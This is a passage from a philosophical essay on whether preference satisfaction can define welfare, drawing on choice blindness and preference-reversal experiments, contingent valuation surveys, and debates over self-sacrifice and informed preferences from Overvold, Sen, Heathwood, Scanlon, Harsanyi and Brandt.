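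Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants across their two experiments noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. The results of the two experiments differed widely, though. In the second, 23 people chose between faces, as in 2005, and later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, some of them perhaps by guessing. Their pupils widened too, though a pupil may react to something that the person hasn't consciously noticed. The evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them is therefore strong for memorable photographs and weaker for faces. It also doesn't transfer easily to the moral survey, where anyone who noticed a reversal could say she had misread the question, as many did.

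Trust also affects what people report. In the first experiment in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, a fake error message interrupted the task and an actor came in to fix it. On the next swapped trial, participants reported 44% of the swaps if he had seemed incompetent and 11% if he had seemed competent. The difference faded before the end of the session, and two more experiments, one of them online with 442 people, found similarly brief effects. Still, participants left most swaps unreported even when they had reason to distrust the experimenters. More recently, Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that 50 people comparing chatbots' answers objected to only 9% of 200 swaps.

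Researchers keep finding that people seldom object, but it is still unclear how many are unaware of the swap. The answer matters less than it might seem for anyone interested in reasons. Ten people in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment reported no swaps at the time, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They knew they hadn't chosen it but explained it anyway, mostly because they thought this was the task. A listener who believed their explanations would still have been wrong about why they chose.

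### Reasons that come late

A reason someone thinks of afterwards can still affect what she prefers from then on. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran two experiments, the first with 140 people, in which they gave participants false information about their own earlier answers on political issues. The participants' attitudes changed, and the change lasted. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* reports a similar experiment in which the shift was still present about a week later. The shift was largest among people the experimenters had allowed to justify the false answers freely.

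The reasons these people gave can't have produced their original answers, because the reasons supported the opposite answers. But giving the reasons seems to have helped produce the later answers. Participants may partly have remembered being in favour and stuck to it, but that alone wouldn't explain why the shift was larger in those who justified themselves at length. One interpretation is that they found their own arguments persuasive, much as the second diner was persuaded by her friend's argument about painless killing. A less flattering interpretation is that people come to believe whatever they hear themselves say. An experimenter could test this by giving participants good and bad arguments for the reversed answer and seeing whether the bad ones moved them less. If both moved them equally, it would be hard to maintain that people hold their preferences for reasons in Griffin and Scanlon's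 sense.

### Bets with two rankings

People may sometimes have no ranking until someone asks for one. Consider bet *A*, an 80% chance of winning £5, and bet *B*, a 10% chance of winning £40. Each is worth £4 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of bets like these and later to price each bet separately. People who had chosen the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the other. The three experiments involved 261 male undergraduates, some of whom played for real money.

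These answers conflict with the idea that a person has one ordering. Let *c*(*A*) be the smallest sum for which someone would sell bet *A*, so that she is indifferent between the bet and the money, and let *c*(*B*) be the same for *B*. If she prefers *A* to *B*, then by Arrow's condition of consistency she also prefers *c*(*A*) to *c*(*B*). Since she prefers more money to less, *c*(*A*) must be larger. Yet many participants who preferred *A* set a lower price for it than for *B*. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, so a large prize raises the price.

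Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, which suggests that the students' reversals did not arise merely because they found the bets strange or didn't care about the result. Slovic concludes in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, rather than merely revealing preferences they already had. Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking will produce the same ordering, and these reversals violate it. They are also awkward for the taste model, because if wanting a bet makes it valuable, then which bet is more valuable depends on how the question is phrased. The economist Robert Sugden argues that people can still want the opportunity to act on whatever preferences they turn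 out to have.

None of this shows that people construct *all* their preferences on the spot. The two diners would both refuse beef however the waiter put the question. But if he asked how much they would pay to avoid eating it, each would have to make up a figure, and might well give a different one if he asked differently. Economists who want to include people's ideals in their calculations usually have to ask for a price, so the answers they get may be unstable even when the refusal is stable.

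### What would you pay to save the birds?

Nobody sells clean seas or the survival of a species in a shop, so economists can't read their value to people off market prices. Contingent valuation is a survey method for filling this gap. A questionnaire describes a public good, such as a programme to protect wildlife, and a way of paying for it, such as a tax. It then asks respondents how much they would pay, or whether they would support the programme at a stated cost. In theory, the answer is the sum *W* for which

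*u*(*m* − *W*, *q*₁) = *u*(*m*, *q*₀),

where *m* is the respondent's income, *q*₀ is how much of the good there would be without the programme, and *q*₁ is how much there would be with it. *W* is the most she could pay without ending up with something she ranks lower than the present state of affairs. The method makes no distinction between someone who enjoys watching ducks and someone who will never see these ducks but thinks it wrong to let them die.

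If respondents think that saving more of the good is better, *W* should rise with *q*₁. It needn't rise in proportion, since the first thousand birds may matter more to someone than the next thousand. In a scope test, researchers ask different groups about different amounts of the good and check whether the groups asked about larger amounts offer more.

William Desvousges and colleagues carried out the best-known scope test in the early 1990s, with funding from Exxon, which was facing claims for damages after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. They asked shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl were dying. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by 10%.

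Someone who thinks it wrong to let birds drown in oil may think it wrong however many there are, and so offer the same sum to save 2,000 as to save 200,000. But the second diner objects to killing because of what each animal loses, so she should think 200,000 deaths far worse than 2,000. If she offered the same sum in both cases, she would be failing to follow her own reason. A better excuse for the shoppers is that the questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of all the waterfowl. Even the largest number was only about 2%, so they may have concluded that the loss was small in every version.

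Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch offered a different explanation in *Valuing Public Goods: The Purchase of Moral Satisfaction* (1992). In a telephone survey of Vancouver residents, they asked one group what they would pay for better environmental services, including disaster preparation. They asked a second group only about disaster preparation, and a third only about equipment and trained staff for rescues, a small part of disaster preparation. The average answers were similar. But when people in the first group divided up the sum they had named, the median amount for rescue equipment and staff was about $1, compared with $25 among people asked only about those. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were buying the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which a small cause can provide about as well as a large one. In a further study, the causes one group would pay most for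 were largely those that another group thought would be most satisfying to support.

If they are right, the figures measure an ordinary want, the wish to feel that one has done one's bit, and give little evidence of how much people value the birds. But the agreement between the two groups doesn't prove this, because people would also find it more satisfying to support a cause they thought more important. Judgements of importance could therefore explain both sets of answers. The economist V. Kerry Smith objected at the time that the survey had described the goods too vaguely for anyone to know what they were paying for. Economists still take seriously the finding that the answer depends on what else is on the list, but moral satisfaction is only one of several explanations for it.

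### The economists' reply

Defenders of contingent valuation say that answers to carefully designed surveys do vary with scope. In 1993, an expert panel led by Arrow and Robert Solow advised the United States government that such surveys could produce estimates reliable enough for courts to use as a starting point in assessing damages. The panel set demanding conditions, including in-person interviews and evidence that respondents would pay more for a larger amount of the good. Richard Carson reviewed the available tests in 1997 and found that most of them did show a response to scope. He blamed the failures largely on vague descriptions and hurried interviews. The questionnaires that shoppers in Atlanta filled in fell far short of the panel's recommendations.

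In a later example, a 2017 study of the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill by Richard Bishop and colleagues found that households would pay about $136 on average to prevent a smaller set of injuries to wildlife and the coast, and about $153 to prevent a larger set that included harm to dolphins and deep-water corals. The result passes a scope test, but the theory doesn't specify how much people should care about the additional injuries, so it can't be used to judge whether $17 is a large enough difference.

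Critics have therefore proposed a stricter test of whether the parts add up. What people would pay for *A*, plus what they would pay for *B* once they have bought *A*, should equal what they would pay for both together. In 2015, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied this test to a survey about the quality of a river system and a lake, and the parts added up to much more than the whole. The strong claim that people ignore quantity is false as a general rule, and the bird study is best read as a warning about one kind of survey. Researchers still dispute whether even the better surveys measure a stable amount that people had in mind.

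### Values that people won't trade

Some respondents refuse to name a sum. They say that the polluter should pay, or that it is wrong to put a price on a species in a survey. Analysts usually call these protest responses and leave them out of the average, which is convenient but excludes some of the people whose ideals least resemble wants.

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied this kind of refusal in *Protected Values* (1997). They defined a protected value as one that people say they will not trade for other things, especially money. In questionnaires, they asked whether acts such as destroying natural forests would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. People who said that no benefit could be great enough also tended to say that causing a small loss was as wrong as causing a large one. They tended to feel angry at the thought of the trade and to deny that anyone had to make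 it. Baron and Spranca suggested that such values come more from rules about what one may do than from concern about how things turn out.

A value like this is a serious problem for the economist's formula. Suppose a company wants to compensate someone for the loss of a forest. It needs a sum *C* for which *u*(*m* + *C*, no forest) = *u*(*m*, forest), but if no amount of money would make up for the loss, there is no such *C*. The person can still have a consistent ranking, in which every outcome with the forest is above every outcome without it, however rich she would be.

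Few people seem to hold such rankings on reflection, however. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of counterexamples to their own refusals, and many then conceded that some benefits would be enough. The second diner would probably do the same. Asked whether anything could justify killing a cow, she might say no at first and then think of a starving child. She would be conceding that one moral consideration can outweigh another, but we can't infer from this how much money, if any, would get her to eat a steak. Baron and Leshner's result is therefore evidence against the claim that protected values are absolute, but much weaker evidence against the claim that people won't trade them for money.

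### Sagoff's skiers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thought these surveys asked the wrong question. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes teaching a class about Mineral King, a mountain valley in California where Disney had planned a ski resort. He asked his students how many would visit the valley if it stayed wild, and few said they would. Many more said they would go if Disney built the resort. He then asked whether the government had been right to approve the plan, and almost all of them said it had not.

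According to Sagoff, the students answered as consumers when they said where they would go, and as citizens when they said what the government should have done. As consumers, people express what they want for themselves, but as citizens they express a judgement about what is right or best for the community, and they expect to have to defend it. Sagoff says an economist who asks what they would pay to keep the valley wild makes a category mistake, because the question treats that judgement as one more thing they want. It is like deciding a trial by asking each juror what a guilty verdict is worth to him.

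A show of hands in one classroom is an illustration, not a survey, and it doesn't show that the students had two conflicting sets of preferences. A student could rank the wild valley first, a resort where she skis second, and a resort she stays away from last. This ranking meets both of Arrow's conditions and explains why her lift tickets would be poor evidence that she had wanted anyone to build the resort. Sagoff's better point is about why she puts the wild valley first. Her classmates could dispute her view that the government was wrong, but finding out how much she would pay wouldn't help them do it, just as the council couldn't answer the second diner's letter by measuring how strongly the diner felt.

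But citizens have to think about costs too. A voter may judge that covering the oil ponds would be worth £20 per household but not £2,000, because at the higher price she would rather the money went to hospitals. Her answer depends on the price and should depend on the number of birds, but it is still a judgement about what the community ought to do. A survey that passes every scope test may therefore still be measuring such judgements, as Sagoff said. Arrow and Solow's panel recommended that surveys ask people to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, which invites them to answer as citizens.

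The disagreement is then mainly about what economists may do with the answers. They add up the amounts households would pay and count them as benefits to those households. A vote in favour at £20 shows that the voter thinks covering the ponds is worth that cost. To record the vote as a benefit of at least £20 *to her*, economists must also assume that her own life goes better when birds she will never see survive.

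## Is a person better off when an ideal they hold is realised?

Suppose the vote passes, workers cover the oil ponds and the birds survive. The voter has paid her £20 and got what she voted for. On the simplest preference-satisfaction theory, this makes her better off, even if she never thinks about the birds again. That is hard to believe, especially when an ideal costs its holder much more than £20.

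### The father's life insurance

*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood, 2011) discusses a case that Mark Overvold published in 1980. A father wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive college. He has little except a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons go to college and lead happy lives. Heathwood adds that if the father had lived, his sons would have done a little less well. He would have occasionally felt guilty, but his life would have been long and satisfying. The father knew all this when he chose.

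Overvold argued that if a person's interest is whatever that person most wants, all things considered, then nobody can ever make a sacrifice, although some people plainly do. An act is a sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what they will lose by it, and could have done something else that would have been better for them. People who act voluntarily do what they most want to do. If they also know the facts, their preference is informed, and on the theory Overvold was criticising, informed preferences determine what is best for a person. On that theory, a voluntary and informed act can't be worse for the person than something else they could have done.

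We can put the same point in terms of utility functions. Let *s* be the outcome in which the father dies and his sons go to college, and *a* the outcome in which he lives. He prefers *s*, so *u*(*s*) > *u*(*a*). If these numbers measure his welfare, he was better off dying at that point than living decades more. Many philosophers of welfare accepted the argument, including Griffin and Richard Brandt, who had once defended the desire theory.

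The father at least did his sons some good, but Robert Adams pointed out in 1999 that people also make sacrifices that help nobody. A woman who loves truthfulness or human dignity may tell the truth, or refuse to abase herself, even when this leaves her much worse off and benefits no one else. Adams called such desires "idealistic". Because people have them, a defender of the theory can't solve the problem just by leaving out what people want for others.

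Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, takes up Adams's problem with a smaller example. You and a good friend have reached the last slice of pizza, and you both secretly want it badly. You say you're full and tell your friend to have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you never regret giving it up, because you think it was the right and selfless thing to do. Eating it wouldn't have made you ill, so you seem to have acted against your own interest, yet you got what you most wanted.

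### Sympathy, commitment and rankings of rankings

Three years before Overvold, the economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint in *Rational Fools* (1977), which contrasts sympathy with commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's suffering makes her feel worse, so that helping them also helps her. She acts from commitment when she chooses something that she expects to leave her worse off than an alternative would. Her concern about torture is sympathy if hearing about it makes her ill, and commitment if hearing about it doesn't make her feel any worse but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

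Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy protests, but when asked which he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got the apple he would have chosen. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. But his anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment, despite wanting the large one.

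An economist who gives the first boy a single ordering can't describe his loss, because that ordering ranks the small apple first. Sen objected to using one ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his remark that anyone who has no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, one ethical and one subjective. Sen thought this was an advance, but *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains that it gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict.

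Sen proposed ranking the orderings themselves. Suppose the second diner can have beef, fish or lentils. Her appetite ranks them in that order, and her ideal ranks them in reverse. A compromise, which she might manage to live by on most days, ranks them fish, lentils, beef. A ranking of these rankings might put her ideal first, the compromise second and her appetite last. It can therefore represent the thought that the compromise is morally better than giving in altogether, which a single ordering of the dishes can't do. It can also represent a wish to have different preferences. One of Sen's examples was a person who wishes she liked vegetarian food more.

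This describes the second diner much better than a single utility function does, but it doesn't show how well off she is. To say that she loses something by ordering lentils, we need to know which of her orderings represents her welfare, and a moral ranking of the orderings doesn't identify it. Sen could leave this question open because he wasn't trying to define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, but anyone who defends that definition has to answer it.

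### Hausman's dilemma

Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that neither obvious answer works. He takes economists to use "preference" to mean a *total* comparative evaluation, one that reflects everything the person thinks relevant, including moral commitments. In that sense, the second diner prefers lentils, so lentils are better for her and refusing beef can't be a sacrifice. If commitments are instead separate from preferences and compete with them, then she prefers beef, and keeping her commitment makes her worse off, as it does everyone who keeps a commitment against a preference. Hausman accepts that doing the right thing is sometimes bad for people, but he doesn't think it should *always* be bad for those who would prefer to do something else.

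One could avoid both results by defining a preference as a ranking by expected benefit to oneself. Hausman notes that people would then, by definition, prefer what they believe is good for them. But this definition can't explain what being good for someone consists in, because we would already have to know that to work out what they prefer. Hausman concludes that anyone who wants to define welfare by preference should use total evaluations, but that this definition of welfare also fails.

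To answer him, a defender needs a theory on which keeping a commitment sometimes makes a person worse off and sometimes does not. It should imply that Overvold's father, Adams's truthful woman and the person who gives up the pizza are all worse off. But suppose a campaigner has spent forty years trying to close the slaughterhouse in her town. She has loved the work, turned down better jobs for it and made most of her friends through it. If the slaughterhouse finally closes, it would be strange to say that the closure has not benefited her.

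### Leaving some desires out

Overvold's own solution was to count only desires about oneself, meaning desires for things that could not possibly happen unless the person existed at the time. The sons could go to college whether or not their father was alive, so his desire that they go doesn't count, and on this account he is worse off for dying. Your desire that your friend eat the pizza doesn't count either, because the friend could eat it in a world without you.

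But the truthful woman wants *herself* to tell the truth, which she can't do without existing. Her desire counts, so if it is her strongest, her ruin again seems to make her better off. The campaigner's desire, by contrast, doesn't count even if she lives to see the slaughterhouse close, because it could have closed after her death. Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, adds that the test excludes an author's desire for people to appreciate her books but includes a desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars. The test sorts desires by their subject matter, which doesn't seem to be what makes some of them matter for welfare.

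Dale Dorsey has an example that suggests no test of this kind will work. Imagine two men who both want to spend their lives vaccinating children in the world's poorest villages. The success of the first man's life depends on this goal. The second would rather do something else but feels that he ought to go. They want the same thing, yet only the second seems to be making a sacrifice. In some such pairs, the men may want slightly different things, since the first wants to vaccinate the children himself and the second only wants someone to do it. But von Kriegstein doubts that this is true of all such pairs, and the second man might think the duty falls on him in particular.

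Other philosophers have looked at where a desire comes from. Henry Sidgwick set aside what people want for others out of benevolence, and Harriet Baber excludes preferences people have in response to feelings of moral obligation, though she admits these may be hard to separate from the rest. If we go further and exclude every desire a person has because of an ideal, the father, the truthful woman and the person who gives up the pizza all count as worse off, as they should.

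If desires based on ideals are excluded, the campaigner gets nothing from the closure, however much she cared about it. Heathwood rejects the exclusion for this reason. He argues that if we truly care about certain values, and don't just coolly or grudgingly subscribe to them, it can be worse for us when nobody realises them. Hedonists, who think only pleasure is good for people, wouldn't say that a pleasure does you no good because it comes from your ideals. Heathwood sees no reason for desire theorists to say this about a satisfied desire.

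The woman who learned to love Bartók because she believed the quartets were good is another counterexample. If we exclude every desire that comes from a judgement of value, her evenings at concerts no longer count as making her better off, and the first diner's dislike of beef counts for more than her love of music. Nobody trying to explain self-sacrifice would want that result. The exclusion also raises Hausman's complaint again, because whatever a person does for an ideal against her other desires will always be a loss to her.

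### Adding up a lifetime

In his earlier paper, Heathwood argued that a defender doesn't have to leave any desires out. Overvold assumed that we find out which life is best for the father by asking which one he prefers when he chooses. We could instead add up the desires he satisfies in each life, weighted by their strength, and subtract the ones he fails to satisfy. The life with the greater balance is better for him, whichever he prefers beforehand.

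Suppose the father's desire for his sons to go to college has a strength of 100. If he dies, he satisfies that desire but frustrates a few others in his last moments, for a balance of perhaps 90. If he lives, he loses the 100, but over the next forty years he satisfies desires worth 400 more than those he frustrates, for a balance of 300. He prefers the life worth 90 to the life worth 300, so he makes a sacrifice after all.

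Critics may reply that nobody who fully understood these totals would choose the smaller one. Heathwood answers that people can know vividly what they will want later without being moved by it now, as when they put off going to the dentist. They can also care more about other things. He imagines a good Samaritan who can either live in luxury while everyone else is miserable, or toil while everyone else flourishes. Even if she knows she would want the luxury and never miss the good of others, she may choose to toil.

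Heathwood has another good reason for adding up desires in this way, one unrelated to self-sacrifice. A person's preferences between whole lives may change several times before they die, but the amount of good in a whole life shouldn't change with those preferences.

The father's case depends on how much of his future he gives up, but with the pizza you lose nothing later on. Heathwood considers a similar case, in which Alice spends Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen although she badly wants to go dancing. He calls it a fallacy to infer that she got more satisfaction at the soup kitchen because she wanted to be there more than at the disco. How good the disco would have been for her depends on what she would have wanted while she was there. She might have wanted very much to hear the next song and forgotten about the soup kitchen. If she would have spent the whole evening wishing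 she were serving soup, Heathwood doesn't think it's clear that the disco would have been better for her.

The same applies to the pizza. If you would have stopped thinking about your friend by the second bite, giving up the slice was a loss. But suppose you would have kept thinking, while eating it, that your friend should have had it, and would have chosen accordingly if you could. The method of totals then implies that giving it up was better for you, even if you longed for the slice and your wish for your friend to have it was only a cool judgement about what was right. By 2019, Heathwood thought this verdict was wrong and agreed with Adams that idealistic desires are an important problem.

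Parfit raised another, older objection to totals. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, which you can always have. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant, though going without would hurt. Your total would rise because you would satisfy a strong desire every day for the rest of your life, but it is implausible that the person who addicted you did you a favour. Parfit suggested counting only desires about the whole of one's life or large parts of it. But the father's preference between his two possible lives is such a desire, and counting it brings back Overvold's problem.

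### Wanting something and being attracted to it

Heathwood's later answer starts from an ambiguity in the word "want". He takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines that he has been working indoors all morning and is about to go for a walk. A note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. Gosling visits him with a sinking heart, and afterwards says that he didn't want to go at all. Someone might object that he must have wanted to, since he was free to take his walk instead. Heathwood thinks Gosling and the objector are both right, because they are using "want" in different senses.

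In the behavioural sense, wanting something means being disposed to try to get it, and the strength of the desire depends on which things the person would choose over others. In the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, wanting something means finding it appealing and feeling some enthusiasm for it. The desire is then as strong as the appeal, which need not match the person's choices. Heathwood proposes that only desires of this second kind matter for welfare.

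You gave your friend the pizza, so in the behavioural sense that was what you wanted most, but eating it yourself was what appealed to you. Only the second kind of desire counts towards your welfare, so you lost out. The truthful woman also lost out if honesty had no appeal for her that day and she spoke only because she thought she had to. The addict's daily injection does him no good if he takes it as mechanically as Quinn's man turns on radios. If he eagerly looks forward to it, Heathwood accepts that it benefits him, much as a harmless new hobby would. The father's case is harder, because he may be passionately attracted to the idea of his sons at college. To show that he made a sacrifice, we have to count the many things that would have attracted him later.

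Heathwood acknowledges that real cases are mixed. You may be quite pleased to see your friend enjoy the slice and dislike the thought of having taken it. If these feelings are strong enough, giving it away is better for you. This answers Hausman in a way the other proposals couldn't, because it means that keeping a commitment makes some people worse off but not others, depending on how they feel about what they are doing.

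On Heathwood's account, the closing of the slaughterhouse benefits the campaigner greatly because she is attracted to it. A colleague who had worked beside her for forty years from a sense of duty, without ever feeling any enthusiasm for the cause, would get nothing from the result, even though he made the same choices and gave up the same jobs. The account also implies that a person sacrifices less as an ideal takes hold. When the second diner first gave up beef, she lost something she enjoyed. If by fifty she finds it revolting, she loses nothing by refusing it. That seems right, and her refusal can still deserve praise because, as Heathwood argued in the earlier paper, a praiseworthy act need not be a sacrifice.

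The verdict on the colleague is harder to accept. Heathwood defends it by imagining a being that plays chess to win, as IBM's computer Deep Blue did, but finds winning unappealing and doesn't mind losing. He thinks that winning does this being no good, and most people would probably agree. But a person who acts without enthusiasm may be very different. The depressed woman with the unfinished book might force herself to write the last chapter without any desire to. Her life would still seem to have gone better than if she had left the book unfinished. Heathwood could say that the book attracted her before she was ill and may do so again. If she never recovers, though, he has to rely on a desire she no longer has, and philosophers disagree about whether such desires count.

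### Wanting something for one's own sake

The difficulty with self-sacrifice is part of a wider one, which Stephen Darwall named the scope problem. People want many things that seem to have nothing to do with how well their own lives go. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a train and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better.

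Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it *for her own sake*. Philosophers usually describe a desire by saying who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds the person or thing for whose sake someone has the desire. He writes D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*) to mean that agent *A* desires that *x* be the case, with strength *s*, for the sake of target *t*. For example, a daughter who is up for an award might accuse her father of wanting her to win for his sake and not for hers. He could want her to win just as strongly for either reason, so the difference must lie in *t*.

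Parfit wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit. You want your friend to have the pizza for your friend's sake, but you also want to eat it for your own, so you lose by giving it up. The father wants college for his sons' sake. The truthful woman may not want to be honest for anyone's sake, in which case honesty brings her no benefit to offset what she loses by it. If she wants to be honest for her own sake, as part of the person she hopes to become, Barrett holds that her honesty benefits her, though she may still lose more by it than she gains.

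Barrett denies that wanting something for someone's sake simply means wanting it as something good for them, which would make his theory circular. A parent can tell a grown child who lives a pleasant and villainous life, "I want you to be good, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." The example shows that the two ideas differ, but it also raises a doubt about Barrett's theory. If the parent can want virtue for the child's sake without thinking that it adds to the child's welfare, the child can want virtue for his own sake in the same way. On Barrett's theory, virtue would then add to his welfare just because he wants it in that way. Barrett can reply that people may be wrong about what benefits them, but he hasn't explained why wanting something for one's own sake, a relation he regards as too basic to define, should determine what benefits a person.

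The campaigner is a serious problem for this proposal because she may want the slaughterhouse closed only for the animals' sake. Barrett describes a friend who campaigns for a local law for the sake of less advantaged neighbours, and he accepts that passing it would not make her better off, since she doesn't want it for her own sake. That sounds right for someone who has spent a weekend handing out leaflets, but not for someone who has campaigned for forty years. Von Kriegstein makes a similar objection about parents, who surely benefit when their children thrive, even if they want this only for the children's sake. Barrett answers that in close relationships people come to want such things for their own sake too. The campaigner may likewise want her life's work to succeed partly for herself. But if she doesn't, Barrett's theory implies that she is worse off than a vainer campaigner who does,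 and her selflessness seems the wrong reason to deny that she benefits from her success.

### An ideal that matters and a life that goes well

The difference between the campaigner and Parfit is the campaigner's forty years of work. Scanlon describes a man who greatly admires a woman and wants her struggle and sacrifice to end in success and happiness. His desire may be well informed, and it might grow stronger if he knew more about her. But if he has no other connection with her, Scanlon says, her fate doesn't affect the quality of his own life. Her success may matter a great deal, and his desire for it may be strong and well founded, without its benefiting him.

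Scanlon accepts that ideals can affect their holders' welfare. He thinks that part of what makes a life go well is success in one's *rational aims*, the aims one has and has no good reason to give up. Living up to an ideal, such as being an honourable person, counts as success of this kind. The composition of a distant star would not normally affect anyone's welfare, but it might affect that of an astronomer who had given her career to a theory about it. Similarly, closing the slaughterhouse is an aim for the campaigner but only a hope for a distant admirer. Scanlon's account also covers the grudging colleague and the depressed author, who both have aims worth pursuing even if nothing about those aims appeals to them at the moment. But it is no longer a preference-satisfaction theory, because an aim counts only if it is worth having, and someone has to judge whether it is.

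von Kriegstein tries to keep this advantage while relying only on people's attitudes. He suggests that desires don't divide neatly into those that matter for welfare and those that don't. If you hope that the stranger on the train recovers and then forget him, his recovery does nothing for you. If you secretly paid some of his medical bills, it does a little, and if you spent years running a foundation to find the cure, it does a lot. On this view, a desire matters in proportion to how far the person has acted on it or resolved to, and once she knows the thing has happened, what matters is how much pleasure she takes in it. Overvold's father therefore does gain something if his sons flourish, since he gave his life for it, but he may have given up far more. This seems a better description of him than saying that their success means nothing to him. It is less convincing that effort should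 count whatever it is spent on, since a man who devotes years to counting blades of grass would benefit as much as the campaigner.

Scanlon also separates how well a life goes for the person living it from how valuable it is, and both of these from whether it is worth choosing. The father's life may have been more admirable for being shorter, but only because he gave something up. If we said that he must have benefited because he got what he valued most, we would overlook this sacrifice and misreport his reasons, since he chose as he did because of what college would do for his sons. Likewise, the second diner could be right about animals and no better off for it, or wrong and still have a better life for having worked with others in the cause.

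Scanlon thinks people seldom need to know where their own welfare ends. A good parent feels a child's loss as her own and has no reason to work out how much of it is hers. But an economist adding up benefits to households does need to know. A warden who has looked after the marsh for thirty years may well have a better life if the birds survive, and so may someone who watches them every Sunday. The voter who ticked a box and thought no more about it may have judged correctly that saving the birds was worth £20, but her vote gives the economist no reason to record a benefit to her.

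## Can preferences be corrected without bringing in a separate standard of value?

Suppose the warden has campaigned for years for covers on the oil ponds because he thinks the oil is killing the ducks on his marsh. The covers go on, and then a vet discovers that the ducks have been dying of botulism, which flourishes in stagnant water. The warden has got what he worked for, but it hasn't helped the ducks, and he wouldn't say it has helped him much. If he had known this, he would have wanted fresh water in the marsh instead. Most preference-satisfaction theorists would therefore look to his informed preferences, the ones he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning.

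This seems to correct him by his own standards. He cares about the ducks, and the vet has only told him what is killing them. But people can know all the facts and still want things that look worthless. It is less clear how a theorist could correct them without deciding what is worth wanting.

### What Harsanyi and Brandt would correct

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He had earlier called these "true" preferences. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a useless drug because he thinks it is the best one. Ron's informed preference is for the drug that works.

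On Harsanyi's account, a reasoned preference depends on how desirable the person finds various features and on how far she believes each option has them. A simple formula, which isn't Harsanyi's, may help. Suppose a person ranks options by

*V*(*x*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + …,

where each *f* is how much of some feature she believes option *x* has, and each *w* is how much weight she gives that feature. Harsanyi would replace her beliefs with the facts and leave her weights alone. If two people had the same correct information, he says, any remaining difference between their preferences would have to come from their attitudes, which depend on temperament, experience and social influence.

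Harsanyi also sets aside preferences he calls spurious, which he doesn't regard as real preferences. For example, some people wash their hands dozens of times a day because of a compulsion, and others persuade themselves that they like whatever is fashionable.

Richard Brandt's test, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), applies to desires one at a time. The person pictures, vividly and repeatedly, what would happen if he satisfied the desire and what would happen if he didn't. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. In the formula, the facts may change the weights as well as the beliefs, but nobody judges the weights. As Griffin explains, the person only has to register the facts, not appreciate them in any richer sense.

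The two corrections give different results for an addict who thinks he would be much better off without his drug, but who still craves it no matter how often he pictures the relevant facts. By Brandt's test, the craving is rational. Harsanyi found this unacceptable because it lets an arbitrary psychological procedure replace the addict's own judgement. He pointed out that a "stronger" desire can be one that the person feels more intensely, acts on, or would prefer to satisfy. For example, a smoker who asks a doctor to help him quit would prefer to satisfy his desire to quit, even if he still acts on his desire to smoke.

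Brandt could answer that the addict's desire to quit would also survive the test, and that the test doesn't determine which desire should take priority. But something has to, and in Harsanyi's example it is the addict's judgement that he would be better off without the drug. If this means only that quitting would satisfy more of his other wants, Harsanyi can easily accept it. If it means that life without the drug is better, the addict has already made a value judgement, and his preference follows from it.

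### The man who counts blades of grass

Griffin's dilemma is about how strong the correction should be. People sometimes get what they want and find that they are no better off, so a theory of welfare can't rely on actual desires. Brandt corrects desires only for errors of fact and logic. To test this, Griffin imagines that he always wants to be the centre of attention. He knows that this offends people and causes conflict, and he has spent fifteen years in psychoanalysis thinking about these facts. The craving persists even though he has made no logical error, so it is rational by Brandt's test. Getting attention may spare him some frustration, but it is hard to believe that satisfying the craving must make his life go better.

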